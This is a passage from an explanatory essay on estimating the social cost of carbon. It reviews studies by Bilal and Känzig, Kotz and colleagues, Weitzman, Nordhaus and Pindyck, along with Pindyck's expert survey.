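Statistical studies of GDP don't have to list every kind of damage. Most compare how a country's economy performs in warmer and cooler years. To keep worldwide booms and recessions from distorting the result, researchers subtract any effect shared by all countries in a given year. This also removes any harm that global warming does to all countries at once.

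Bilal and Känzig estimated that common harm using the planet's average temperature, which fluctuates naturally because of volcanic eruptions, solar cycles and El Niño. They separated these fluctuations from the long-run trend and tracked world GDP per person in the years that followed. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a temperature shock scaled to 1°C lowered GDP, and the loss peaked at 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 22 percent. In data for 43 countries since 1860, the loss peaked at 18 percent.

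These shocks fade, so Bilal and Känzig converted the results into the effect of a permanent 1°C rise, a loss of 22 to 34 percent of GDP. They then used a growth model to project the effects of 2°C of warming between 2024 and 2100, which would bring the total since preindustrial times to 3°C. GDP per person in 2100 would be 53 percent lower than without that warming (confidence interval 29 to 77 percent). The SCC exceeds $1,200 a ton (interval $399 to $2,015). The estimates are this high even though the model assumes that warming affects the level of output, not its growth rate.

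When Bilal and Känzig used the temperatures of individual countries instead of global temperature, their estimate of the social cost of carbon fell to $149, which is similar to other estimates and not statistically significant. They attribute the difference to extreme weather such as droughts, heat, high winds and heavy rain, which follows global temperature more closely than local temperature and accounts for about half of the estimated effect.

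Bilal and Känzig published the study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, but there are reasons to be cautious about its results. Global average temperature provides only one value per year, so even the longer dataset has just 160 values, and a few warm years that happened to come before economic trouble could affect the result. The estimates held up when Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and when they left out El Niño and volcanic eruptions. Their results also imply that GDP per person would be more than 20 percent higher today if the world had not warmed since 1960. They argue that nobody noticed such a loss because it built up in small steps, which is possible but hard to verify.

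Another very high estimate was later retracted. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study in *Nature* that used data for regions within countries to examine how average temperature, rainfall, and daily variability and extremes affect growth, and for how many years. They projected that mid-century incomes would be 19 percent lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. By 2100, the loss would reach 62 percent, about three times as much as in similar earlier studies, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

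In the first of two critiques that appeared in August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that much of the result depended on faulty data from Uzbekistan. As PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains, the figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences. The figures from 2000 onward came from another source, so the data contained a large artificial jump between 1999 and 2000. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62 to 23 percent, according to the news report in Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*.

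The second critique, by Schötz (2025) in *Matters Arising*, was statistical. Kotz and colleagues had divided each country into about 20 regions on average, which gave them many more observations than a study of whole countries. Schötz showed that the part of growth the model does not explain is correlated across regions of the same country, with an average correlation of 0.65. If the correlation were perfect, 20 regions would provide no more information than one. After Schötz allowed for this correlation, the results were no longer statistically significant. The original study had found that damage under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but after the correction they did not become distinguishable before 2100.

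Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, added controls for economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometers apart. The estimated mid-century loss fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. The estimated cost fell to $32 trillion a year, according to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the team retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. The team said it would submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still leaves out strong correlations between more distant regions in the same economic zone.

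By then a network of central banks had used the original estimates in its climate scenarios, as the EDHEC Climate Institute notes. The episode supports a weaker version of Pindyck's complaint. Kotz and colleagues estimated damages from data, but five years of data from one country had a disproportionate influence on their projection for the whole world. The critics could find the error because the data and code were public, whereas an arbitrary equation has no data to check.

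### Warming beyond the range of the data

Pindyck's claim that damage functions have no empirical foundation is no longer accurate for moderate warming. Researchers have now measured effects on deaths, crops, energy use and GDP, and can test one another's results, but they don't agree on the size of the damage. Pindyck wrote in 2013 that there was a rough consensus, "perhaps completely wrong", that damage would be small at 2 or 3°C. Damage estimates at 3°C now range from 3.1 percent in DICE-2023, through Howard and Sterner's 7.1 to 12.6 percent, to Bilal and Känzig's 53 percent from future warming alone.

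Pindyck's criticism still applies to every approach at much higher temperatures. He noted in 2015 that studies of weather cover short periods and small fluctuations, and that none describes an economy 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5°C. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge a version of this limit. To estimate the effects of permanent warming, they must assume that the relationship between temperature and GDP holds beyond the shocks in their data, and that people respond to lasting, expected warming as they did to temporary surprises.

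The sectoral models extrapolate too. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture implies higher social cost*, the study behind the agricultural damages in GIVE, estimates losses at 1, 2 and 3°C and extends a straight line beyond 3°C. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Howard and Sterner found only five usable estimates for warming above 4°C, three of which may themselves have been extrapolated from lower temperatures. They left all five out of their preferred calculation. They also assumed that damage rises with the square of temperature, partly because they had too few estimates to fit a more flexible curve.

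In the working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on their damage function for large temperature increases because they had calibrated it for 1 to 4°C. They consider this range appropriate because temperatures in their scenarios stay within it for the first 100 years. This reasonably defends a central estimate, especially at a discount rate that gives little weight to later centuries. It does not defend the Interagency Working Group's calculation, which ran to 2300 and allowed climate sensitivity to reach 10°C, so some runs must have gone far beyond 4°C.

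The earlier comparison of squared and cubed damage gives much the same result for DICE-2023. Its damage function sets the loss at 0.3467 percent of output times T², which is 3.1 percent at 3°C and 12.5 percent at 6°C. A cubed version with the same loss at 3°C would give 25 percent at 6°C. New evidence has nearly doubled the damage coefficient since 2016, but the choice between 12.5 and 25 percent still depends on an assumption about the curve's shape.

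## Tail probabilities and why random draws do not supply them

How much the shape of the damage curve at 6°C matters depends on how likely the world is to warm that much, and modelers have to supply that probability as well as the curve.

Even a small probability of catastrophe can have a large effect on the results. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that climate change will halve consumption. The expected loss is 1 percent, but with η at 2, people would give up about 2 percent of their consumption to remove the risk, because losing half hurts more than fifty times as much as losing 1 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, they would give up almost 5 percent. In DICE-2023, the total damage from 3°C of warming is 3.1 percent of output. An analyst who cannot tell a 2 percent chance from a 5 percent chance therefore cannot say whether the risk of disaster matters less or more than everything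 else in the damage function.

This is why Pindyck considers the possibility of a catastrophe an essential driver of the SCC. He defines a catastrophe as a very large fall in human welfare, whereas climate scientists usually mean a large rise in temperature, such as 7 or 8°C by 2100. On Pindyck's definition, a rise of 7°C would not be catastrophic if people adapted well, and a smaller, more likely rise might be. The probability of a catastrophe depends on both how far the planet warms and how the warming affects people, and he thinks economists know much less about the effects on people.

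Pindyck (2012) explained in *The Climate Policy Dilemma* that his own calculations had led him to this view. He had fitted probability distributions to the studies the IPCC surveyed and calculated the share of GDP society should be willing to pay to keep warming in 2100 at or below 3°C. With ρ at 1 percent or more, that share was under 2 percent for almost any η between 1 and 4. A strict climate policy might cost more than 2 or 3 percent of GDP a year, so he concluded that the case for one had to depend on outcomes far outside these distributions.

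Pindyck exaggerates when he writes that IAMs ignore catastrophic outcomes. PAGE has a separate term for catastrophic damage, and DICE-2023 includes an allowance for tipping points. But the developers choose the catastrophe's probability and severity, so running the model cannot reveal either.

### How a small error about feedback becomes a large error about warming

Even the better-understood half of the problem, the chance of high temperatures, is hard to pin down. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, explained why with a short formula. If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Call this λ₀. The initial warming alters clouds, ice cover and other parts of the climate, which causes more warming. If each degree leads to a further f degrees, and those lead to more in turn, the total is

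λ₀(1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = λ₀ / (1 − f)

With λ₀ at 1.2°C, climate sensitivity is 3°C if f is 0.6, 4°C if f is 0.7, 6°C if f is 0.8 and 12°C if f is 0.9. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore adds 1°C, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 6°C.

A small error in f changes the estimate of sensitivity by roughly that error multiplied by λ₀/(1 − f)². An error of 0.05 in f therefore changes the estimate by about half a degree when sensitivity is near 3.6°C, and by about one and a half degrees when it is near 6°C. As a result, symmetrical uncertainty about f produces lopsided uncertainty about warming. In one of Roe and Baker's examples, f follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The middle estimate of sensitivity is then 3.4°C, but the 95 percent range runs from 2°C to more than 12°C.

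More research on feedbacks helps less than one might expect. Suppose it halves the standard deviation of f from 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves the mean at 0.65. The probability that sensitivity exceeds 8°C falls from 16 to 2 percent. (The 16 percent includes values of f above 1, for which the formula breaks down.) But the probability of a value between 4.5 and 8°C stays at 18 percent. Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress would not narrow the range much. The IPCC's likely range narrowed modestly, from 2 to 4.5°C in 2007 to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. This fits their forecast, but fits less well with the view, which Pindyck cites from an accompanying article in *Science*, that climate sensitivity may be unknowable.

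The Interagency Working Group used Roe and Baker's distribution, adjusted to match the IPCC's figures and cut off at 10°C. Pindyck accepts that the group did the best it could with the information available, but he thinks it understated the uncertainty. Roe and Baker simply assumed f is normally distributed, and nobody knows its true mean or spread.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this kind of ignorance could overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, including the discount rate. His model compares the present with a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is 1 and future consumption is C = e^y, so a negative y means that people end up poorer. The argument has four steps:

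1. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηy), to the people who receive it. This value rises exponentially as y falls. With η at 2, it grows more than sevenfold each time y falls by 1.
2. If y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, very low values become unlikely even faster than this, so the expected value of the extra unit is finite.
3. In reality the spread is unknown, and researchers must infer it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the observations gives a different distribution, called Student's t. It looks almost normal in the middle but has a fat tail, meaning that its extreme outcomes become unlikely more slowly than exponentially.
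4. The value of an extra unit now rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value is infinite, and there is no limit to what society should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future.

Collecting more data does not change the result, because any finite number of observations leaves the tail fat.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He added a minimum level of consumption to the model, below which people die, and tied it to what society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. In his theorem, the expected value grows without limit as the value placed on survival grows. Estimates of the value of an individual life are roughly 100 times annual consumption per person. A civilization is presumably worth more, but nobody knows how much.

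The value placed on survival has a large effect on how much society should pay to avoid extinction. In Weitzman's example, η is 2, there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and survival is worth 1,000 times consumption. His utility function then implies that society should pay 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. If survival is worth only 100 times consumption, the same function gives 33 percent.

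To show that climate change might be such a case, Weitzman made what he called crude estimates of extreme warming. From the studies in the IPCC's 2007 report, he took a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C, which corresponds to an f of 0.83. He then added 0.067 to f for greenhouse gases that warming might release from thawing soils and other natural stores, which raises 7°C to 11.5°C. He settled on a 5 percent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C.

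### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution deserves more attention, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed the reply. He showed that a fat tail is not enough. Suppose that the probability of a very low consumption level c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit is then infinite only if

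η ≥ k + 1

The tail must therefore be very fat, or people must be very averse to risk. The value of an extra unit of consumption must also rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found this unrealistic. A utility function with this property implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth, however small the chance that it would.

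He looked for evidence about k in the economic disasters of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For declines in output of at least 15 percent, k was about 4. He took 3 as a representative value, so η would have to be at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe. But for declines of more than 70 percent, k was about 2.4, so an η of 3.4 would be enough, and that is within the range of 1.5 to at least 4 that Pindyck reports from macroeconomics and finance. The estimate for these extreme declines is very uncertain, and all the data at the far end of the tail come from Liberia. None of the disasters struck the whole world at once, so they may be a poor guide to a global disaster.

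Nordhaus also objected to the temperature estimates. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies, which is correct only if all the studies use the same data. If they are partly independent, combining them should produce a narrower range than that of the average study. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue that climate sensitivity could hardly exceed about 12°C, and a distribution with an upper limit cannot have a fat tail.

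Weitzman had anticipated this last argument. He wrote that even if physics limits warming, nobody can set a convincing limit on the loss of welfare at such temperatures. He also warned that removing the infinity leaves a very large number that depends on where the analyst places the limit. Nordhaus's own framework allows for this. It distinguishes cases where the tail is irrelevant, cases where a best policy exists but depends heavily on rare events, and cases where no best policy exists, and Weitzman's warning fits the second kind.

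Nordhaus was right that Weitzman's theorem does not establish an unlimited willingness to pay for climate policy. But Weitzman's practical warning still holds. An analyst who cuts off a distribution at 10°C should show how much the answer changes with a different cutoff. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details.

### Why fat tails alone do not justify strict abatement

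Pindyck too thinks that the case for strict abatement depends on catastrophe, but in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) he argued that economists were paying too much attention to whether the tail is fat.

He compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, a thin-tailed exponential and a fat-tailed Pareto. Both give about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C, but they differ greatly at higher temperatures:

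| Probability of warming of at least | 6°C | 10°C | 20°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (thin tail) | 5.0% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| Pareto (fat tail) | 7.5% | 4.1% | 1.7% |

He then assumed that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. This drastic damage function gives a 91 percent loss at 10°C, compared with 19 percent in the then-current version of DICE. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 + T)² times its normal value. The average of this multiplier is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto, as in the dismal theorem.

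The infinity disappears if the value of an extra unit stops rising at some point. Pindyck's formulas give the following results for different stopping points:

| Value stops rising at | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C (83 percent loss) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C (91 percent loss) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C (94 percent loss) | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

If the value stops rising at 5°C, the case for abatement is stronger under the thin-tailed distribution, which gives more weight to warming of 2 to 4°C. If it stops at 10°C, the two cases are almost equal, and if it stops at a higher temperature, the case is stronger under the fat-tailed one. Pindyck concluded that a significant chance of catastrophe can justify strict abatement whether the tail is fat or thin. Limiting the value removes the infinity, but the result still depends on where the limit is set, which nobody can test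 and which is as much a matter of judgment as Weitzman's valuation of survival.

Pindyck also pointed out that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes. A society might pay 10 percent of GDP to avert any one of twelve equally serious threats if it were the only one. But it cannot pay 120 percent to avert all twelve, so it must be willing to pay less for each. Weitzman's list of comparable dangers included pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". In 2009 he thought none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition.

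### The case against Monte Carlo simulation

Many modelers respond to uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a model's inputs from probability distributions. Pindyck argues that this achieves nothing when the distributions are guesses.

His main evidence comes from the 2012 paper, in which he compared three distributions for warming in 2100: a thin-tailed gamma distribution, a moderately fat-tailed Fréchet distribution, and Roe and Baker's distribution, which has an extremely fat tail. He gave all three a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 2.1°C, and considered each a credible description of what scientists knew. He then calculated how much society should pay to keep warming at or below 3°C.

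The results differed widely, and the thin-tailed gamma distribution gave the highest figures. Roe and Baker's distribution gave very low figures for every value of η Pindyck tried. The two fat-tailed distributions concentrate most of their probability between 1 and 4°C, leaving less for 5 to 8°C. They put a little more probability on extreme temperatures, but not enough to affect the calculation much. The match between the three distributions is slightly artificial because the mean and variance of Roe and Baker's are not finite, so Pindyck had to calculate them over temperatures up to 50°C only.

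A simpler example shows that the effect of choosing one distribution over another depends on the damage equation. In one forecast, warming is equally likely to be 1 or 5°C. In another, it has an 80 percent chance of being 2°C and a 20 percent chance of being 7°C. Both have a mean of 3°C and a variance of 4. If damage is proportional to the square of temperature, expected damage is identical, because the average of T² is 13 in both cases. If damage is proportional to the cube, the averages are 63 and 75, so the second forecast implies 19 percent more damage. Taking more random draws from a model that uses the square would not reveal this difference.

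Pindyck's other objection is that random draws can vary the coefficients of an equation but cannot correct its form. A thousand draws of π₂ in the DICE damage function produce a thousand curves that all depend on the square of temperature. Increasing the number of runs a hundredfold cuts sampling error by a factor of ten, but it does not reduce the error from a wrong distribution or a wrong equation. The Interagency Working Group's 150,000 runs for each discount rate therefore made its average SCC precise without making it equally reliable. The Monte Carlo runs in Jones's AI model have the same limitation.

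### What simulation can do

Defenders of simulation can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that a modeler can vary the form of an equation as well as its coefficients, as PAGE does with the power of temperature in its damage function. *A tale of tails* (2011) describes a modified IAM in which both climate sensitivity and the power of temperature can have a thin, intermediate or fat tail. Running such a model shows which of these choices changes the SCC most, and so where better evidence would be most valuable. This is hard to work out by intuition because the inputs interact.

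Pindyck's own experiment supports this defense, although he says one can learn "Nothing" from applying arbitrary distributions to an arbitrary function. By changing the distribution while holding the rest of his model fixed, he learned that the probability of warming of 5 to 8°C can matter more than the fatness of the tail. When he doubled the assumed effect of warming on growth, willingness to pay roughly doubled. These findings usefully show how the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and they would be hard to reach without a model.

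The defense is weaker when modelers average their results into a single expected SCC, because they must then decide how much weight to give each equation and each distribution. If the squared and cubed damage functions fit the existing data equally well, equal weights are natural but still a judgment, as they were for the Interagency Working Group's five scenarios. Including more functional forms also helps only with possibilities that someone has thought of. Simulation is therefore best suited to testing whether a policy looks sensible under many assumptions. A policy that passes has real support, even if nobody can say how likely each assumption is.

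### Adding tipping points to the models

Some modelers have changed the structure of IAMs to include tipping points, such as the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the death of the Amazon rainforest and a reversal of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. As recently as 2010, Nordhaus wrote that economists had done little work on tipping points.

Pindyck mentions one early exception, a version of DICE that Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek developed in 2013. It uses stochastic dynamic programming, a method for finding the best decision in each period when the future is random. In an ordinary Monte Carlo exercise, each run contains no uncertainty, because the computer draws the inputs at the start and then calculates a single future. With stochastic dynamic programming, the decision maker inside the model has to choose a policy without knowing what will happen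 next. The model can therefore include a reason to cut emissions early that separate runs leave out, which is to lower the chance of an irreversible event.

DICE-2023 is simpler and includes tipping points only as a loss that grows smoothly with temperature and reaches 1 percent of output at 3°C. A guaranteed loss of 1 percent of output is easier to bear than a 2 percent chance of losing half of it, although the expected loss is the same.

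In either approach, someone has to supply the probabilities. Suppose that crossing a tipping point would permanently reduce output by 10 percent. If the chance of crossing it is 0.2 percent a year, the probability of crossing it within a century is 18 percent, and the expected loss by then is 1.8 percent of output. Doubling the yearly chance to 0.4 percent raises the expected loss to 3.3 percent. Economic records include no ice sheet collapse, so economists cannot use them to estimate either the yearly chance or the 10 percent loss. Both figures have to come from physical models of the climate or from the judgment of specialists.

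## Pindyck's alternative: asking experts about outcomes

Pindyck would ask specialists directly how likely climate change is to cause a very large loss of GDP, how far emissions would have to fall to prevent that loss, and what discount rate to apply. These questions are simpler than ones about ice sheets, and they leave out climate feedbacks and the damage function.

### From nuclear war to carbon emissions

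Pindyck outlined the idea at the end of his 2013 paper, with the Cold War as a precedent. Nobody had data or a model that could give a reliable probability of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts instead considered plausible events, even unlikely ones, and assessed the possible damage in much the same way. He thinks this work was useful because it helped governments judge the benefits of arms control agreements.

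For climate change, he suggested starting with a plausible range of catastrophes and giving them probabilities that a range of economists and climate scientists would accept. An analyst can then calculate the present value of averting them. If that value stays large for all reasonable choices of ρ and η, it supports a strict climate policy.

The precedent fits a yes-or-no decision better than it fits a tax. A government considering a treaty only needs to know that the benefits clearly exceed the costs, and a rough probability may be enough to show that. A carbon tax must be set at a specific rate, and doubling the probability of a catastrophe roughly doubles the benefit of averting it.

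Pindyck uses a comparison with insurance to explain why ignorance is no reason to wait. Homeowners insure against fire without knowing the exact chance of one, because a fire could ruin them. In his later book *Climate Future*, he still argues that society "should push hard to reduce CO2 emissions as much as possible", according to a review from the Independent Institute.

This argument justifies buying some protection but does not establish how much. An insurance company can set a premium because it has records of many fires, but nobody has such records for climate catastrophes.

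### The average social cost of carbon

In 2015 Pindyck turned the proposal into a price. He imagined experts who see a 20 percent chance that climate change will reduce GDP by 10 percent in 50 years, a 10 percent chance of a 30 percent loss, and a 5 percent chance of a 50 percent loss. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of GDP. The experts do not have to agree on whether such a loss would come from extreme warming or from unexpectedly severe effects of moderate warming. The analyst calculates the present value of avoiding these outcomes, B₀, and the total cut in emissions needed to avoid them, ΔE. The average SCC is

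S = B₀ / ΔE

The usual social cost of carbon (SCC) is a marginal figure: the harm done by one extra ton of emissions. The average SCC is the total benefit of a program of emission cuts divided by the number of tons it avoids. If each ton cost exactly the average SCC to avoid, the program would break even.

In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) gives several reasons for preferring the average SCC to the marginal SCC. No expert can say what a single ton will do, so a survey cannot produce a marginal figure. The marginal SCC also changes over time, and it gives the right carbon tax only if emissions are already on the best possible path. The average can guide policy for longer. But it is a poor guide to how far to cut emissions, because if the first half of the cuts removes most of the danger, the last ton avoided is worth much less than the average.

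Pindyck illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical expert who gives these probabilities for the loss of GDP in 50 years:

| Loss of GDP | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 10% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The calculation at a discount rate of 4 percent has five steps:

1. **Find the loss that the policy prevents.** The expected loss is about 5.1 percent of GDP. The policy eliminates the two worst outcomes, which together have a 9 percent probability. Scaling up the other probabilities to total 100 percent gives an expected loss of about 2.3 percent. The policy therefore saves 2.8 percent of GDP in year 50. Call this saving D.
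2. **Extend the loss to other years.** Pindyck assumes that the loss in year t is zₜ = z_m(1 − e^(−βt)). It starts at zero and rises toward a maximum, z_m, at a speed set by β. With β at 0.01, the loss roughly doubles between year 50 and year 150.
3. **Calculate the benefit.** With world GDP (Y₀) at $75 trillion, growth (g) at 2 percent and T at 50 years, the present value is B₀ = βY₀D / [(R − g)(R + β − g)(1 − e^(−βT))], or about $89 trillion.
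4. **Calculate the emission cut.** Emissions are 33 billion tons a year (Q). They would grow by 2 percent a year under business as usual (m₀), and the policy makes them shrink by 2 percent a year instead (m₁). The total cut is ΔE = (m₀ − m₁)Q / [(R − m₀)(R − m₁)], or about 1.1 trillion tons.
5. **Divide.** $89 trillion over 1.1 trillion tons is $81 a ton.

The 1.1 trillion is a discounted total of tons, not a physical count. Pindyck assumes that avoiding a ton costs the same every year after adjusting for inflation, so avoiding a ton later costs less in present value. He therefore discounts future tons at the same rate as future benefits. Assuming constant costs is a compromise, because new technology makes cutting emissions cheaper, deeper cuts make it more expensive, and it is unclear which effect will be stronger.

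To show how much the catastrophic outcomes matter, Pindyck also considers a policy that prevents all climate damage by cutting emissions 5 percent a year. The average SCC is then $124, but it falls to $55 if the chance of losing 20 percent or more is zero.

### Why the discount rate matters less in this example

Pindyck repeats the $81 calculation at other discount rates:

| Discount rate | Benefit (B₀) | Discounted tons (ΔE) | Average SCC |
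|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $712 trillion | 5.87 trillion | $121 |
| 3% | $267 trillion | 2.64 trillion | $101 |
| 4% | $89 trillion | 1.10 trillion | $81 |
| 6% | $26.7 trillion | 0.41 trillion | $65 |

Raising the discount rate from 2.5 to 6 percent divides the benefit by 27, but it also divides the number of discounted tons by 14, so the average SCC falls by a little less than half. In the usual calculation, the analyst divides by one ton emitted today, which discounting does not change. The Interagency Working Group's average SCC for 2010 was $35 at 2.5 percent and less than $5 at 5 percent. Pindyck's formula gives $121 and about $71 at the same two rates.

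This stability arises partly because GDP and business-as-usual emissions both grow by 2 percent a year in the example. The term R − g in the formula for B₀ therefore equals the term R − m₀ in the formula for ΔE, and the two cancel. The average SCC is then proportional to (R + 0.02)/(R − 0.01), which falls only from 3 to 1.6 as R rises from 2.5 to 6 percent. If business-as-usual emissions grew by 1 percent instead, the average SCC at 2.5 percent would be 4.5 times the figure at 6 percent, compared with 1.9 times in Pindyck's table.

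The formulas also require R to be higher than both growth rates. If R were 2 percent, the median rate that experts recommended to Drupp and colleagues, B₀ and ΔE would both be infinite in this example.

### The 2016 survey

To replace the hypothetical expert with real ones, Pindyck searched a publication database for climate change research from the previous ten years. He kept the most cited tenth in each of five fields, from economics to atmospheric science, and found email addresses for 6,833 authors. He contacted them in March and April 2016. About 1,000 replied, but many skipped questions or gave answers that made no sense, and only about 9 percent of those he contacted gave usable answers. After he dropped outliers, 534 responses remained for the group estimates.

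The questionnaire took about ten minutes. It asked for:

- the average growth rate of emissions over the next 50 years under business as usual
- the most likely loss of GDP from climate change in 2066 and in 2150
- the probability that the loss in 2066 will be at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent
- the growth rate of emissions needed to bring the chance of a loss of 20 percent or more close to zero
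- the discount rate for judging climate policy
- the respondent's field of expertise, and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for each of the other answers

Pindyck told respondents that the loss of GDP should include indirect harm, such as deaths, social unrest and damage to ecosystems. For scale, he mentioned that US GDP fell by 25 percent in the Great Depression.

He first calculated an SCC for each of the 386 people who had answered enough questions. He used a discount rate of 3 percent for everyone, which was close to the average answer. He then fitted several probability distributions to each person's answers. With the best-fitting distribution for each person, the average SCC was $291. The average was $174 among economists and $316 among climate scientists.

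The individual answers behind these averages varied widely. About a third of the respondents had an SCC below $100, while a few were above $1,000, the highest at about $1,800. Since Pindyck had fixed the discount rate, the spread came mainly from opinions about damage. Their estimates of the most likely loss in 2066 ranged from 2 to 30 percent of GDP. In 2015 Pindyck had predicted that economists and climate scientists would reach a consensus on such questions relatively easily, or at least agree on a range, but the survey did not support this prediction.

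For the group estimates, he fitted a single distribution to everyone's answers. He tried a thin-tailed gamma distribution, a fat-tailed Fréchet distribution and a lognormal distribution, whose tail lies between the two. All three implied a chance of about 26 percent that climate change would reduce GDP by 20 percent or more within 50 years. The experts' combined answers thus put the odds of a loss approaching the scale of the Great Depression at about one in four. The resulting SCC depended heavily on whose answers he included:

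| Respondents | Number | Average SCC |
|---|---|---|
| All, without the top and bottom 5 percent | 534 | $209–$295 |
| All, without the top and bottom 10 percent | 409 | $147–$243 |
| Confident, without the top and bottom 5 percent | 230 | $108–$138 |
| Confident, without the top and bottom 10 percent | 212 | $67–$86 |

Confident respondents, those who rated their confidence in their answers about probabilities at 3 or higher, expected about the same most likely loss as everyone else but usually gave extreme losses a lower probability. Pindyck considers about $80 right for someone who excludes outliers and gives more weight to economists and confident respondents, and about $200 right for someone who treats all the experts equally. Both figures are well above the government's estimate at the time, roughly $40.

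The lower figure is not necessarily more reliable, because the survey included no questions with known answers to test whether the confident respondents were better at judging probabilities.

### The limits Pindyck concedes

Pindyck does not present any of these numbers as his conclusion. He writes that the experts vary too much to support a single estimate or even a narrow range, and that he wanted to suggest an approach rather than produce a figure for climate negotiations.

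Pindyck also distinguishes his survey from a full expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgments from specialists. An elicitation usually involves interviews, where the interviewer can check that an expert understands the question and challenge inconsistent answers. He lacked the resources for interviews, and strict confidentiality rules prevented him from following up. Some climate scientists may not have known exactly what GDP includes, and some may never have thought about a discount rate.

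The people who replied may also differ from those who did not. Pindyck hoped they were better informed, but they may simply have had stronger views. Some may have exaggerated the danger to influence policy. He kept no information about individuals, so he could not test for this.

Errors in the experts' answers may not cancel out. An expert who should say 2 percent can be too high by 20 points but too low by only 2, so careless answers tend to raise the average probability. Errors also tend to raise the average discount rate, which lowers the SCC. Pindyck does not know whether the combined bias raises or lowers the SCC.

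The policy scenario is arbitrary as well. Pindyck chose a loss of 20 percent because some of the survey's testers thought a 10 percent loss was impossible to avoid, while others found 50 percent too speculative. It is unclear whether any cut in emissions could rule out a 20 percent loss, and respondents may have disagreed about what "near zero" means.

The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced some answers. Respondents read that the growth rate of emissions under business as usual might fall to about 2 percent before they estimated it, and their average answer was 2.3 percent. Some of the agreement on this point may therefore reflect the suggested figure.

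### A small model with its own assumptions

Pindyck acknowledged in 2015 that his method is also a "model", though a very simple one that involves no pretense of knowing the damage function. Its assumptions are easier to see because it is simple, but they are no less arbitrary, and some have large effects.

The estimated social cost of carbon depends on the choice of probability distribution. For the economists as a group, the gamma distribution gives $149 and the Fréchet gives $348, though both fit the answers about equally well, explaining 42 and 43 percent of the variation. Pindyck criticized integrated assessment models for the same weakness when he compared squared and cubed damage functions.

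The result can also change sharply with small differences in growth and discount rates. European and North American respondents gave almost the same average for the most likely loss, about 12 percent in 2066 and 30 percent in 2150. Under the gamma distribution, however, the group SCC was $341 for Europeans and $207 for North Americans. On average, the Europeans chose a slightly lower discount rate (2.6 percent versus 2.9) and expected slightly slower emissions growth (2.1 percent versus 2.3). Entering these averages in the formula reproduces nearly all of the gap. When Pindyck calculated individual estimates with the same two rates for everyone, both regions averaged about $284.

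The average SCC can therefore be sensitive to such choices. The discount rates in the survey were only slightly higher than the growth rates, so differences such as R − g and R − m₀ were close to zero, and a change of a few tenths of a percentage point altered them greatly.

Another problem is that the formula for the assumed path of losses does not limit them to 100 percent of GDP. With the average β from the survey, a 50 percent loss in year 50 grows to 100 percent around year 107 and then keeps rising. Limiting the loss to 100 percent would reduce the present value of that outcome by nearly 30 percent, at the survey's average discount rate and 2 percent growth.

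The survey also leaves a difficult part of the modeling to the respondents. To say what growth rate of emissions would prevent a 20 percent loss, an expert has to connect emissions to concentrations, temperature and damage. IAMs make this calculation explicit, but Pindyck did not ask respondents how they reached their answers. He accepts that some of them may rely on IAMs.

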